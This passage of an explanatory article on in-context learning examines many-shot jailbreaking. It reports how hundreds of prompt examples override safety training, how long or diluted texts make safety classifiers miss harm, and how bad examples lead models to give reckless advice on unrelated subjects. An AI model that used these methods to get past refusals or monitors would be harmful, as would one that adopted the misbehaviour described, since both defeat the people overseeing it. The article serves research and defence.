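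But the Bayesian law's success depended partly on how the team simplified it. The full law has 31 adjustable numbers for five sources, and its error of 0.182 was larger than any in the table. The winning version has 16, close to the power law's 15. Another simplification with 16 had an error of 0.060, hardly better than the power law. The scoring may also have favoured the Bayesian law slightly, because it measured errors in the probability, whereas Anthropic proposed the power law for the NLL.

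On seven real models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the formulas again fitted about equally well. Their average errors were 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. These errors were about six times as large as those on the artificial data.

Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian, only that their behaviour is compatible with it. But they have some evidence that a power law can't offer, because the parameters in their formula have meanings they could check. They drew the training text equally from all five sources, and the fitted priors were roughly equal. Longer examples, which contain more information, mostly had a higher efficiency k.

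A straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats power laws in training as empirical models that hold over a limited range rather than as universal theorems, because the slope can change from one range to another. The range from 1 to 128 examples covers only about two factors of ten, and many smooth curves look nearly straight over a range that short.

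Quite different processes can also produce the same power law. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) builds on an explanation of training curves by Michaud and colleagues (2023), in which a model learns many separate tasks one at a time, starting with the most common. Suppose the second task is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth, and so on. After the model has learned ten tasks, the remaining ones make up 5.8% of all task occurrences, and after a hundred, 0.6%. The loss thus falls smoothly as a power law, even though the model learns each task in a single jump.

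Something similar could happen with prompts. The NLL in Anthropic's curves is an average over many questions. If the model switched to the new behaviour at a different point for each question, the average could fall smoothly even though the curve for each question was S-shaped. This is only a possibility, but it would make the Bayesian law and the power law compatible.

### Circuits that copy earlier patterns

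Researchers have looked inside the models to learn more than curve fitting can show. A model attends to earlier tokens through many small units called attention heads. One type, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If a text has mentioned Daphne Barrington and Daphne appears again, an induction head raises the probability of Barrington.

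*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) traces the main evidence for induction heads to Olsson and colleagues (2022), who studied models with only one to three layers. Induction heads appeared during training as the models got better at using earlier text, and removing the heads made the models worse at it. But Olsson's team measured this by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is not the same as learning a task from examples.

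Yin and Steinhardt therefore tested 12 models, the largest with seven billion weights, on tasks with ten examples each. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task. To find the function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on a task, inserted it into prompts with shuffled answers, and checked whether the correct answer became more likely. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads stayed in place. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy sharply.

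Induction heads still appear important in other experiments. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights performed at chance level on artificial token sequences after these heads were removed, and a model with 3 billion performed much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. Copying is probably more useful for predicting such sequences than for tasks in ordinary language, which may explain much of the conflict between these results and the others.

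*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) also found that removing the strongest induction head made small models worse at a copying test, but removing the feed-forward block in the same layer, which processes each token separately, did at least as much harm. Across the eight models, the strength of the induction heads was not significantly linked to how much a model gained from context, though a real link could easily go undetected in so small a sample.

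The two kinds of head may be related, since Yin and Steinhardt found that some function-vector heads begin as induction heads during training, while none changed in the other direction. Researchers have also found heads that seem to copy something more abstract than a token. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied sums whose answers are off by one, and found heads that work much like induction heads but pass on the operation instead of a particular number. The output of the "symbolic induction heads" in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) closely resembles a function vector. Such heads are a better candidate than heads that copy tokens to explain the many-shot override, because the model has to pick up a way of behaving and apply it to a new question.

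To explain why the effect grows so regularly, Anthropic's researchers proposed a simplified mechanism in which one attention head averages the information from all the examples, and the rest of the model uses only that average to answer. The average of n random examples differs from its long-run value by an error that shrinks as 1/√n, which is why an opinion poll of 400 people is twice as precise as one of 100. Small errors in opposite directions push the model's answer in opposite directions, so their direct effects cancel on average. The remaining effect depends on the square of the error, which shrinks as 1/n. The average probability of the answer therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1.

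Arora and colleagues object that this mechanism predicts a plain power law, while curves that flatten at both ends fit real models better. This objection is not very strong, because most of the differences in fit were insignificant and the argument about averages only holds for large n. A more serious problem is that the mechanism always gives an exponent of 1, whereas the measured exponents vary with the model and the task. Anthropic's researchers left testing the mechanism to future work.

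### In-context learning as hidden training

Developers train a model by gradient descent, which moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Some researchers think a model does something equivalent when it processes a prompt, although its weights stay the same. This would help explain the regular curves, since the loss in ordinary training also tends to fall as a power law.

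*Context Collapse* (2026) reviews the early evidence, which comes from transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) trained to learn linear relations such as y = 3x from examples. Akyürek and colleagues found that the outputs closely matched those of standard methods, including gradient descent and ridge regression. Ahn and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, the best possible one-layer transformer performs one step of a form of gradient descent, and that each further layer can add another step. Ridge regression is also the Bayesian solution to such problems under common assumptions, so the same results can support the Bayesian account. But these models were trained on only one narrow kind of problem, and a model trained on ordinary text may learn differently.

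Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a result that also covers more realistic transformers. In each layer, attention produces a list of numbers, a, for the current token, and the next part of the network multiplies it by a table of weights, W. Adding examples to the prompt changes a to a + d. The result is exactly what the layer would have produced without the examples if its weights had been W + ΔW, where

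ΔW = (W·d)·aᵀ / |a|²

We can check this with single numbers in place of the lists. If W is 2, a is 3 and d is 1.5, the layer computes 2 × (3 + 1.5) = 9 with the examples. The formula gives ΔW = (2 × 1.5) × 3 / 3² = 1, so the changed layer computes (2 + 1) × 3 = 9 without them.

Each further token in the prompt changes ΔW again, and Dherin and colleagues show how to write these changes as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this is partly just algebra, because any series of additions takes that form given a suitable choice of error measure for each step. The result also holds for prompts with no examples and for an untrained network with random weights. The steps exactly match gradient descent on the actual task only for a simplified form of attention with specially chosen weights. In experiments with linear relations, the hidden changes closely followed those of real fine-tuning,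 which is better evidence, though again from a very simple task.

ΔW also differs from a real training update because it depends on the token that the model is processing, whereas fine-tuning makes one change to the weights that applies to every token. Learning from a prompt and fine-tuning can lead to very different answers, as they did in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment with fictional celebrities. If learning from a prompt were simply a form of fine-tuning, the results should have been much closer.

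## Can examples in a prompt override safety training?

By 2023, researchers knew that a few examples of unwanted behaviour in a prompt could influence a safety-trained model. Longer context windows then let Anthropic test up to 256 examples, and it published the results in April 2024. Each prompt contained many examples of behaviour that the model's developer had trained it to avoid, followed by a new request. In one set of tests, the new request was for something harmful, such as disinformation, and a classifier (a model that sorts texts into categories) labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Other tests checked whether the model would insult a user who had asked something harmless, and whether it would answer yes-or-no questions about its character as a psychopath might.

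Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 in the tests with harmful requests and insults, while 256 worked consistently, though not every time. In one test with 205 examples, Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer to 61% of requests involving deception. It adopted the unwanted behaviour almost completely in the tests with insults and character questions. The longest prompts the team tried with harmful requests had nearly 70,000 tokens, about a fourteenth of a million-token window. The rate of harmful answers was still rising at that length, so the results don't show where it would have levelled off.

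A separate part of the team repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and got consistent results. A programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the findings, but both groups worked at the same company and tested the same model.

The team also gave the character questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70 billion weights) and Mistral 7B. About 128 examples were enough to make all four, and Claude 2.0, adopt the unwanted answers. These models came from four companies and differed greatly in size, so the weakness was not limited to one developer's training. But answering "yes" to a question about psychopathy harms nobody, and it may be easier to get a model to do that than to help with a weapon. The comparison left out Google's models because Google did not give outsiders access to the probabilities needed to calculate the NLL.

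The larger Claude 2.0 models had steeper slopes, so they needed fewer examples. Anthropic found this particularly worrying because larger models could also do the most harm.

These numbers have limited relevance today because all five models date from 2023 and the tester needed access that let them supply a dialogue history. Companies offered this access to software developers, but not to ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude.ai. Anthropic had also briefed other AI developers before publishing and put some defences in place on its own systems, so even in April 2024 the figures did not describe every product.

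### What safety training did to the curve

Anthropic's researchers also measured the curves at several points during both the imitation and reinforcement learning stages of training. As training went on, the intercept rose but the slope did not fall. The unwanted answer started out less likely, but adding examples to the prompt raised its likelihood as effectively as before.

A made-up case shows what this looks like. Suppose α is 0.5 and K is 0, and training raises C from 2 to 6. The probability of the unwanted answer is then:

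| Examples | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.0025 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 256 | 0.88 | 0.69 |

With one example in the prompt, the unwanted answer is about 55 times rarer after training, so a tester who used only one example might call the model safe. With 256 examples, most of that difference is gone. The NLL curves before and after training are parallel lines on logarithmic axes, and reaching any given NLL takes nine times as many examples after training.

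Whether that is enough protection depends on how many examples fit in the window. If each takes 125 tokens, as Ackerman and Panickssery estimated for theirs, a window of a given size sets a maximum. From this one can work out how unlikely the answer must be after one example if a full window is to bring it only to a probability of one half:

| Context window | Examples that fit | Required probability, α = 0.25 | Required probability, α = 0.5 |
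|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 32 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 |
| 1 million tokens | 8,000 | 1 in 700 | 1 in 10²⁷ |
| 10 million tokens | 80,000 | 1 in 115,000 | 1 in 10⁸⁵ |

A developer could plausibly train a model to meet the requirement even for the largest window if the slope is the shallower one, but with the steeper slope the requirement is easy to meet at 4,000 tokens and practically impossible at a million. A company that lengthens an existing model's window without further safety training therefore weakens the model's protection, even though the weights that produce refusals may hardly have changed. Larger models have steeper slopes, which makes the problem worse.

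Anthropic's researchers thought a higher intercept might be enough for a product with a limited context window. They doubted the gain would last, because anything else in a prompt that makes the unwanted answer more likely from the start partly cancels it by lowering the intercept. They would have preferred a slope near zero or a higher floor K. Ordinary training did not noticeably change K either, and even training aimed at this weakness left the slope about the same.

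The calculation in the table works best for short answers such as "yes". For insults, the NLL in Anthropic's tests was above 100, which means that exact answer had a probability of less than one in 10⁴³. Yet with enough examples, Claude 2.0 insulted users nearly every time, using other words. For long answers, the power law shows whether examples are making the unwanted text more likely, but developers can't use it alone to predict how often the model will misbehave.

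The curves during training covered only a few dozen examples, so the claim that the slope stays the same at thousands is an extrapolation. The higher intercept could also partly reflect a general effect of reinforcement learning, which can make a model more certain of its most likely wordings and so raise the NLL of all other text, harmful or not. The team tested this experimentally and concluded that it was not the main reason.

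### Behaviour that comes back

Arora and colleagues used the Bayesian law to study the same question. Under this law, training can make an unwanted behaviour rarer in two ways, and examples can fully reverse only one of them. If training lowers the prior, the behaviour starts out less likely, but enough examples will still produce it. If training lowers P₊, the probability of the behaviour's typical answers under that behaviour, the probability of those answers levels off at a lower value. In the earlier example, the character shown gave the answers 80% of the time. If training had cut that to 50%, no number of examples could have raised the probability above 50%.

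The team first tested this on the small models they had trained on artificial text from five random sources. They fine-tuned the models on only one source, which represented the behaviour a developer wants. The other four represented behaviour the developer wants to suppress. They then put examples from each source in the prompt and fitted the law to see which of the law's parameters had changed.

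A small amount of fine-tuning shifted the prior strongly towards the favoured source, but the models retained the rules of the other sources, and examples from a suppressed source could bring it back. The prior shifted abruptly as fine-tuning increased, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. Together with Anthropic's finding that larger models learn faster from examples, this suggests that a larger model may need more safety training to get the same protection.

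Heavier fine-tuning changed more than the prior. The models began to give lower probabilities to the correct symbols from the four suppressed sources even after seeing examples of them, so they were losing the ability to predict those sources. With enough fine-tuning, examples no longer fully restored the suppressed behaviour. But these amounts of fine-tuning were very large compared with ordinary safety training. The largest fine-tuning set was equivalent to five passes through the pre-training text, which was as much as the 16-layer model had seen in all of pre-training.

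The team also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred text came from the favoured source and the rejected text from one of the others. DPO affected the models' knowledge of all five sources. Even the favoured source's correct symbols became less likely. This is a known side effect, probably because DPO rewards only the gap between the two texts' probabilities, which can widen while both texts become less likely. With more DPO, all the formulas fitted the curves less well, which makes the estimates of the prior harder to trust.

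These experiments show that fine-tuning can, at least in principle, remove an ability rather than just discourage its use. It is less clear how far this applies to real safety training. The models had at most 114 million weights, and a source of random symbols is only loosely comparable to a habit of answering harmful requests. Developers would also be unlikely to accept a real model that had forgotten four-fifths of what it learned in pre-training.

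Arora and colleagues therefore compared a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after Meta fine-tuned it to follow instructions and behave safely. They used two sets of reasoning questions, three character questionnaires and a new set of harmful requests based on HarmBench. For each version of the model and each set, they wrote 50 prompts that filled the context window and recorded the probability of the relevant part of every answer. They discarded the results from the last tenth of the window, where many models got worse.

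The fine-tuned version had a lower prior for all the unsafe behaviours. But as the examples accumulated, the weight on the unsafe behaviour rose towards its maximum in both versions. Arora and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduced the prior but not the model's ability to learn the behaviour from a prompt. They suggest this may be because developers use so much less computation for fine-tuning than for pre-training.

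This agrees well with Anthropic's result, even though the two teams used different formulas and different companies' models. But Arora and colleagues compared only one pair of versions, and they had to infer the prior by fitting a law that describes real models no better than its rivals do. The fine-tuned version learned better from its prompts than the original overall but not on the harmful requests, which fits less neatly. Its training may have slowed learning on those requests a little, or the difference may come from the original version, which had trouble with such long prompts.

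### Does this undo the training?

Examples in a prompt do not override safety training in the literal sense. They leave the model's weights unchanged, so its refusals are intact in the next conversation and for every other user. Fine-tuning a model on unwanted behaviour, by contrast, produces a changed model that others can copy and use.

Examples can, however, outweigh safety training within a single prompt. This happened in the five models from 2023 and in Llama 3.1 8B, when the tester could supply the examples and the context window was long enough to hold them. The effect can be partial. With 205 examples, Claude 2.0 still refused or otherwise avoided a harmful answer to well over a third of the requests about deception.

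Researchers disagree about whether the override also shows that safety training was shallow from the start, leaving a model that would still comply with any request. Arora and colleagues lean towards thinking it was. They cite many studies in which fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour only superficially and was easy to get around. Their own comparison of the two Llamas also supports this view, because examples could not have restored the old behaviour so fully if training had changed what the model can do.

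But a model may give way to enough evidence in its prompt even if what it learned in training was not superficial. Anthropic's paper cites a proof by Wolf and colleagues (2023) that, if a model updates on its prompt as Bayes' theorem prescribes, some long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour the model is capable of. On that assumption, a prompt could override good training as well as bad, and only the length needed would differ. The experiments with swapped labels support the same conclusion. Thirty-two examples led text-davinci-002 to call praise "negative" most of the time, but that is little reason to think its grasp of English was shallow, since it had learned the word's meaning from an enormous amount of text.

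It is also unclear what deeper training should aim for. A model has to know a lot about harmful requests to recognise one, and a novelist may reasonably ask it for a scene in which one character insults another. The ability to write harmful text will therefore probably remain in some form, and the practical question is how firmly training keeps the model from using it. The override alone is weak evidence of how deep the training goes. Arora and colleagues' estimates are better evidence because they separate willingness from ability, but they depend on the Bayesian law being roughly right. For a company worried about misuse, this dispute matters less than the number of examples that fit in the context window.

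### Refusals in little-known languages

Like translation, safety training has little data to draw on in languages such as Kalamang. Developers can't write refusals in thousands of languages, so they rely on the model to carry its refusals over from the languages it was trained on. Models tend to refuse less reliably in languages with little training data. A model may understand a request in such a language well enough to answer it, yet have seen few or no refusals in that language.

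In the power law, this would probably lower the intercept, so fewer examples would be enough to bring out the unwanted answer. The slope could also differ, because models learn less well from text they only partly understand, and that would raise the number of examples needed.

Published safety tests don't always make this easy to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of that model, includes results from three multilingual benchmarks under capabilities. The headings on harmful requests, child safety and mental health name no languages, although the tests themselves may well cover several.

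We can only infer how safety training applies to a language that the model learns only from its prompt, because the studies of Kalamang and of invented languages measured translation, not refusals. A model that depends on a word list has to work out what a Kalamang sentence means before it can act on it. If it does so by writing an English translation in its reasoning, the request then appears in a language where its safety training is strongest, which should help it refuse harmful requests. If it instead goes straight from the sentence to an answer, it may not detect the harm.

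Poor understanding also limits the damage, since a model that translates even short Kalamang sentences only roughly would probably garble a detailed technical request. The risk is greater for languages that a model already handles fairly well but that safety training has barely covered. As models get better at using reference material, more languages may join that group while the material is in the prompt.

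### Where current models stand

The leading models of late 2026 have had much more safety training than Claude 2.0, and their developers report clear progress against attempts to get around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes that model as significantly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories" (sequences of messages and actions). In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to obtain forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got through.

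The system card's robustness section describes two kinds of test for harmful requests, both run without the filters OpenAI adds in its products. One uses a fixed set of prompts that other models wrote to get past the defences of earlier GPT models. Half of these prompts came from an attacking model that played no part in producing Astra's training data, so Astra could not have done well on that half just because it had seen the attacker's style before.

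In the other test, an attacker converses with the model over several turns and adjusts its approach based on the model's answers. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. If a model had an independent 99% chance of withstanding each attempt, it would have only a 37% chance of withstanding 100 attempts. Astra improved on earlier models in this test too, against attackers quite unlike those used in its training.

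Neither test measures the many-shot override. In the second, n is the number of separate tries, whereas Anthropic's n was the number of examples in a single prompt. In a real conversation, the model writes its own replies, so if it refuses at every turn, the context fills with refusals, which if anything should encourage it to keep refusing. Hundreds of examples of compliance would instead push it towards complying. A model could therefore do very well in long conversations and still have the same slope as Claude 2.0.

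A higher refusal rate on fixed prompts doesn't show whether examples can override safety training either. It gives only one point on a curve, and either a higher intercept or a lower slope would produce the increase. OpenAI's robustness section has no test that varies the number of examples, so it doesn't show which of the two its new training methods achieved. The section's remaining tests cover prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, but following a hidden instruction differs from picking up a pattern from examples.

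Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 are more mixed. According to the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model gave harmless responses to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on questions about illegal substances. In conversations of several turns, its responses were safer than Opus 5's on biological weapons but less safe on surveillance and influence operations. As a coding or computer-use agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In its cyber tests, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, its term for the most serious kind of bypass.

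The summary mentions no test with many examples. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company broadened its alignment testing, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, to cover longer tasks. A long task gives a model more chances to go wrong by itself, and that is worth testing, but it isn't a prompt full of bad examples. In the card for Opus 5, long context has a heading of its own only among the capabilities. (Opus 5.5 is itself no longer Anthropic's latest model. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the card of a newer and moderately more capable one.)

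The reported results suggest that refusals have become harder to get around in general, and some of that progress probably carries over to many-shot prompts. But they don't include an updated version of the 2024 curves, with a measured slope, for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, although both have context windows that hold thousands of examples. A company may have run such tests without publishing them, since Anthropic has known about the problem longest and told its competitors before it told the public.

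Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes a measure called preserved thinking, which stops developers from editing the model's earlier context. It applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic introduced it to make it harder to copy the model by training another on its outputs, but it may also restrict the kind of access that the 2024 tests depended on.

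The NLL is harder to use on these models as well. Claude 2.0 began its answer at once, so the probability of a given answer depended only on the prompt. Opus 5.5 always reasons first, and Help Net Security reports that developers can't switch this off. The probability of an answer therefore also depends on the reasoning, which differs between runs, so the tester would have to average over many runs. OpenAI says that reasoning helps its models follow safety rules and resist attempts to bypass them. That is plausible for many-shot prompts too, because the model could recognize the attack before it answers, but the examples could also influence the reasoning.

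## Is it learning from the examples, or the length of the prompt?

A prompt with 256 examples is much longer than a prompt with five. Claude 2.0 may have given harmful answers at 256 examples because it had learned the behaviour from them, or because it refuses less reliably in any long prompt. Anthropic's curves can't fully separate these explanations, since the number of tokens grew with the number of examples. A model is at risk mainly when someone supplies a great many examples, unless length is the cause, in which case it could also give harmful answers to someone who has simply been chatting for hours.

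### What each explanation predicts

The simplest explanation is that the model learns the unwanted behaviour from the examples, as it learns to sort a bank's messages. If so, the content of the examples should matter a great deal, and harmless text of the same length should have no effect.

A related idea is that the model infers from the examples what kind of assistant it should be. Pre-training exposed it to the words of many characters, such as careful doctors, con men and fictional robots, and safety training made a helpful and harmless assistant its usual character. Several examples of an assistant giving reckless advice suggest that the assistant in this conversation is a different character. If this is right, the model should also become reckless about subjects the examples never mention, and a handful of examples may be enough.

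Length could also weaken refusals by itself, in at least two ways. Developers may do most of their safety training on short prompts, so a 100,000-token prompt would be unlike any in which the model learned to refuse. Or a harmful request in a long prompt may get too little attention, because the model divides a fixed total among all the tokens and the request's share tends to shrink as the prompt grows. In either case, filling the prompt with a chapter of a novel should weaken refusals as much as filling it with harmful examples.

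| Test | Learning | Character | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text of the same length | No effect | No effect | Same effect as bad examples |
| Questions unrelated to the examples | Little change | Bad answers there too | Weaker refusals, but no new bad behaviour |
| More examples | Steady growth | Fast rise, then level | Growth only because the prompt gets longer |

The learning and character explanations overlap, because Arora and colleagues' Bayesian law treats learning as a choice among possible behaviours, and a character is a very broad behaviour. The explanations differ mainly in how far the effect should spread.

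Some of Anthropic's results suggest that length isn't the whole explanation. With enough examples, Claude 2.0 insulted users who had asked something harmless, whereas a model that had only lost its ability to refuse would normally have answered politely. The character questions are also short, and about 128 of them were enough to change Llama 2's behavior. If Anthropic used the standard version, which has a 4,000-token window, the prompt can't have been long.

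### Refusals in long, harmless prompts

However, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that in many-shot prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, the length of the context mattered more than its content.

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of prompt length without including any examples of bad behaviour. They used AgentHarm, a test in which a model with simulated tools receives harmful tasks, such as fraud, and similar harmless ones. They padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens of other text, usually random tokens, and measured how often each of four models refused the harmful tasks.

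As the prompt grew longer, the refusal rate of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rose from about 5% to nearly 40%. The rate for xAI's Grok 4 Fast fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half the starting rate according to the main text. GPT-5 refused very often at every length. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at first, then much more often as the prompt approached the limit of its context window.

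Neutral text can therefore change how often a model refuses, which the learning account doesn't predict. Refusals rose and fell erratically, whereas thinly spread attention should only have reduced them. This pattern fits better with the idea that the models had learned to refuse in short prompts, and that these prompts were too unlike the ones they had learned from. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals.

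The models also became worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano completed 80% of them without the added text and 40% with it, and Grok 4 Fast completed none at 200,000 tokens. A lower refusal rate doesn't make a model more dangerous when it can no longer do the task. In the many-shot override, by contrast, the model stays capable enough to do what the examples show. The test also had only 44 different tasks, and the refusal figures come from prompts full of gibberish.

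### Why safety classifiers miss harm in long texts

The most detailed study of length tests safety classifiers, the separate models that check a chat model's inputs and outputs. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short texts, each labelled safe or unsafe in earlier tests, in neutral passages from Wikipedia. They gave the resulting 30,400 texts, which ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, to 15 openly available classifiers, counting the strict and loose settings of two of them separately.

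On average, the share of unsafe texts that the classifiers recognised fell by 50 percentage points between the shortest and the longest texts. WildGuard's share fell from 86% to 0.1%, while that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell only from 84% to 69%. Accuracy on safe texts hardly changed, falling by 1.3 points on average. The classifiers therefore mostly shifted towards labelling everything safe, rather than becoming confused in general, although four of them also produced a fair number of unusable answers at the greatest length.

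To find out whether the cause was length itself or the small share of harmful text, Chen and colleagues ran a control in which they filled the whole text with copies of the unsafe passage. These are the percentages of unsafe texts that the classifiers recognised:

| Rest of the text | 256 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral passages | 76.0 | 25.1 |
| Copies of the unsafe passage | 85.4 | 67.5 |

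With copies, the loss was 17.9 points instead of 50.9, so dilution explains most of the failure. Roughly a third of it remains without dilution.

The team then looked for the mechanism in six of the classifiers. A simple calculation shows why dilution could matter. Suppose an unsafe passage has 100 tokens, and each gets ten times as much attention as a neutral token. In a text of 300 tokens, the passage receives

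100 × 10 / (100 × 10 + 200) = 83%

of the attention. In a text of 32,000 tokens, it receives 3%. The measured fall was milder. Attention to the unsafe passage dropped by a factor of three to five while the text became 128 times as long, probably because a few attention heads are good at finding such passages. The top 5% of heads accounted for between 28% and 52% of all the attention that the unsafe passage received.

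As attention to the passage fell, so did the gap between the classifier's scores for "unsafe" and "safe". The two were still correlated (0.65) after the team controlled for the length of the text. To test whether attention was a cause, the team multiplied the attention that the best heads paid to the unsafe passage by eight. The share of unsafe texts that the classifiers recognised rose by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads didn't help. Reduced attention is therefore a cause, but 6.4 points is a small recovery. Checking the text in separate pieces of at most 512 words worked much better, and removed most of the decline with length.

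Dilution explains less about the many-shot override than it may seem to, because the situations are nearly opposite. In the main experiment, one harmful passage is hidden in a mass of neutral text. In a many-shot prompt, harmful text is everywhere, as in the control with copies, so dilution should have little effect. Yet when Chen and colleagues gave six classifiers many-shot prompts, the average detection rate fell from 93.3% to 39.4% as the prompts became 16 times longer. One classifier's failure had more to do with learning. It gave no valid verdict in 88% of cases, which Chen and colleagues blame on the examples in the prompt, so a classifier built from a language model can evidently pick up a pattern from examples too.

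Most of the texts are also artificial. An unsafe request inserted among encyclopedia articles is unrelated to the text around it, whereas in a real conversation the earlier messages may make it seem more innocent or more alarming. The method assumes that a text stays unsafe however much harmless material surrounds it, and human readers might sometimes disagree. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the need for naturally occurring data. As a partial check, they replaced the Wikipedia passages with real chats, program code and Chinese text. Recognition still fell by 41, 35 and 33 points respectively, so the decline doesn't depend on one kind of filler, but the harmful passages were still inserted.

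### When bad advice spreads to other subjects

If a model infers a character from its prompt, bad examples on one subject should affect its answers on others. Researchers first saw this effect, called emergent misalignment, after fine-tuning, when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour began to give bad answers about unrelated things. In October 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt can also cause it. They explained it as a conflict between staying safe and following the context.

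Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect with tighter controls in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. In their main experiments, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of an assistant giving risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, then asked it one of 64 questions, most of them about other subjects. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers, and in a sample of 320 it agreed with human raters 97% of the time.

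Gemini's answers were both coherent and clearly bad 30.6% of the time after the financial examples and 32.3% of the time after the sports examples. When the same advice appeared as documents to consult, the rates were 0.6% and 0.8%. Some of the questions touched on money or danger, so the team also looked at 35 that were unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. On these, the rates after the examples were nearly the same as before, at 28.6% and 31.4%. When asked about loneliness after a move abroad, Gemini advised the user to cut off all contact with friends and family back home.

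Length can't be the cause here, because the eight pieces of bad advice totalled fewer than 300 words. Liu and colleagues also wrote sensible advice on the same subjects, matching the length of each bad piece to within two words. When the prompt presented the advice as something to follow, the model gave bad answers to 54.3% of the unrelated questions after the bad advice and to none after the sensible advice. Harmful content was necessary, but it had an effect only when the model treated it as behaviour to continue.

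These results fit the character account well. A description of a reckless character, with no examples, had a similar effect. But Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following could explain some of their results, since whether a model behaves badly would then depend on whether the advice it follows is bad. In a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20B, they also found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the bad behaviour. Strengthening that pattern did not produce the behaviour, so they make no claim about what causes the behaviour.

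The number of examples had a surprising effect. This table shows the percentage of bad answers from Gemini, leaving out incoherent ones:

| Examples in the prompt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 40.6 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 27.4 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| False beliefs | 3.3 | 16.1 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 12.7 |

Two examples of reckless financial advice had as much effect as eight, and 64 had far less. In Anthropic's tests, where the new request was of the same kind as the examples, adding examples kept increasing the effect. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini refused more often in the longer prompts, perhaps because it treated a long run of reckless advice as suspect. But they used only one set of examples for this comparison and can't tell whether the number of examples, their content or the length of the prompt caused the decline.

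The effect also depends heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 gave bad answers 10.9% of the time after the financial examples, and Kimi K2.5 only 1.6%, though Kimi reached 6.2% after examples of false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but each test had only 32 answers and could easily have missed a true rate of several percent. Various open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect, even with 128 examples in some cases. Most of them refused or stopped making sense. Bad answers on unrelated subjects therefore appeared in only some models, whereas all five models in Anthropic's comparison took on the character shown in the examples.

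### Ordinary long conversations

Developers have seen safeguards weaken in long conversations, even though people who use a chatbot for months don't fill its context with hundreds of bad examples. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

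OpenAI has since reported progress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's latest models at the time were over 95% reliable on a set of long conversations chosen to be difficult. According to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), later training improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI made all these measurements itself, and the size of the 2026 improvements is hard to judge without the starting rates.

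The 2026 training mainly taught ChatGPT to recognize when something said earlier changes the meaning of a later request. Even if a model's tendency to refuse is unchanged, it can fail at this because it uses long prompts poorly, as many models do on harmless tasks.

Models also stop following instructions as a conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes several studies of this. In one, models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because they paid less attention to the opening message as the text grew. In another, models gradually stopped following limits that the user had set and went back to their default way of responding. Returning to the default needn't weaken refusals, since a safety-trained model refuses harmful requests by default. It is dangerous mainly when the safety rule is itself an instruction in the prompt.

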